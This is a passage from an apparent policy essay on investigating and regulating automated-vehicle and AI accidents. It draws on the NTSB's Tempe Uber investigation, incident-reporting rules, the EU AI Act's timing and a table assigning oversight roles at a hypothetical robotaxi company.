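Courts and regulators need to know what happened, but people who fear punishment have a reason to keep quiet. The National Transportation Safety Board therefore investigates accidents without assigning blame or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages, though lawyers can still gather their own evidence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors with a similar role.

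The Tempe investigation shows how to avoid stopping at the operator's mistake. The NTSB first ruled out her training, fatigue and the car's mechanical condition as causes of the crash. It then established that her distraction mattered by working out what an attentive driver could have done. Next it asked why she was distracted and what else could have prevented the crash, and it identified Uber's weak supervision, the disabled braking system and the missing second operator. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies because these bodies could change the conditions for the next operator.

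A useful test is whether another trained person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. If so, replacing the operator will not prevent the next accident. This was fairly clearly the case in Tempe, since Uber had caught other operators breaking its phone policy.

Another case, which did not involve AI, is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. According to Chiodo and colleagues, a guard went to the wrong attic after the alarm, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Blaming only the guard would overlook that the alarm had not specified where the fire was, that the employee who received it was on his third day and working unsupervised, and that the system did not alert the fire brigade automatically.

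Investigators can also sort errors by their origin. Elish describes a 1974 proposal by the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer to divide "pilot error" into errors caused by the aircraft's design, ignorance, deliberate bad practice, the environment, and psychological or social pressures. An investigator who has to choose among these causes must at least ask why the pilot went wrong.

Even a thorough investigation can leave the wrong impression. The NTSB named only the operator's distraction as the probable cause in Tempe, so Newsday describes it as the main cause. The NTSB could reduce this problem by listing causes according to who was best placed to remove them.

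The NTSB also cannot force anyone to act on its findings. It asked the NHTSA (2020), the federal road-safety regulator, to make voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory for companies testing automated vehicles. A regulator that rejects such a recommendation should at least have to publish its reasons.

### What compulsory reporting adds

An investigation explains one accident in depth, while compulsory reporting can reveal a pattern across many operators. Suppose 20 companies use the same control software, and a flaw causes an incident at each of them once every four years on average. Each company has a 22% chance of seeing an incident in a given year and may dismiss an incident as bad luck, but a regulator that receives every report would see about five a year.

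Reports have to include near misses, because the most dangerous failures may be too rare to count. They also have to include the software version and how much it is used, so that the regulator can tell whether incidents are increasing because of wider use or a higher failure rate. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, and most other serious incidents within 15. The short deadline makes sense if other operators run the same software, although the first report will often be wrong about the cause.

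### When to regulate

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone who tries to control a technology. Early on, regulators can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and change is expensive.

The EU has run into the first half of this dilemma. It adopted its AI Act in 2024, but technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that the requirements were postponed partly so that companies would have access to standards and guidelines before having to comply. The delay also makes the second half worse. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so the 16-month delay will let more systems qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities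 must eventually comply, but have a later deadline.

Heavy duties also cause harm if they delay a safer system. The NTSB told a US Senate committee that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and that automated vehicles and collision avoidance technology could reduce deaths significantly. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. At those rates, a rule that kept Waymo's cars from replacing 100 million miles of human driving would lead to about 278 more crashes.

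This is a serious argument, but it depends on evidence that the new system is safer, which Waymo has for most crashes and Uber did not have in 2018. Light regulation can also cause delay. After the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and other companies slowed their plans. Putting a second person in each car would have cost Uber much less than the suspension did.

Regulators can ease the dilemma by starting with duties that produce evidence, such as naming a responsible company, keeping records and reporting incidents. These duties cost little and should hardly delay a safe system. Regulators can add detailed design standards once the reports show what goes wrong. Early rules should expire unless the regulator renews them, because a rule written for today's cars may be pointless or harmful in five years. Waiting for incidents is too dangerous for systems that could do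 great damage in one failure, such as the control of a national grid, so their operators should have to prove the safeguards in tests first.

### Assigning each act of oversight

An organisation can assign each of the five acts of oversight to a named role, and check that the person in that role has the means to perform it, without waiting for any of these laws. The following table gives an example for a hypothetical robotaxi company.

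| Act | Role | Authority the person needs | Information the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Head of safety, independent of the development team | To refuse a software release or limit where the cars may drive | What changed, known limits of the software, and results of tests on rare dangers such as stopped school buses |
| Monitoring | Duty safety analyst | To declare an incident and call the duty manager at any hour | Live counts of stalled cars, traffic violations and unanswered requests, compared with normal levels |
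| Stopping | Duty operations manager | To pause a district or the whole fleet without asking an executive, and without punishment for a false alarm | Where the cars are, how long they have been stuck, warnings of blackouts or storms, and how long a stop takes in tests |
| Taking over | Recovery supervisor | To reassign remote assistants, send out crews and let police move a car | Each stuck car's location and camera view, what its software is waiting for, and which cars are blocking ambulances |
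| Reviewing | Safety investigator who reports to the board | To obtain any record, interview any employee and require a new approval | Software versions, sensor data, staff messages, staffing levels and earlier near misses |

One executive should answer for the whole arrangement and certify every year that each person has the authority and information listed. If she can't truthfully sign, the company should reduce its service until she can. This gives a regulator somebody to question and gives the executive a strong reason to fix gaps before an accident.

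Uber's operator in Tempe had to monitor the car, stop it and take over from it alone. The table separates these jobs so that one person's lapse is less likely to make all three fail. Each role also needs a trained deputy with the same powers to cover absences. Citigroup's mistaken order and the failure of Britain's flight-planning system both happened on public holidays.
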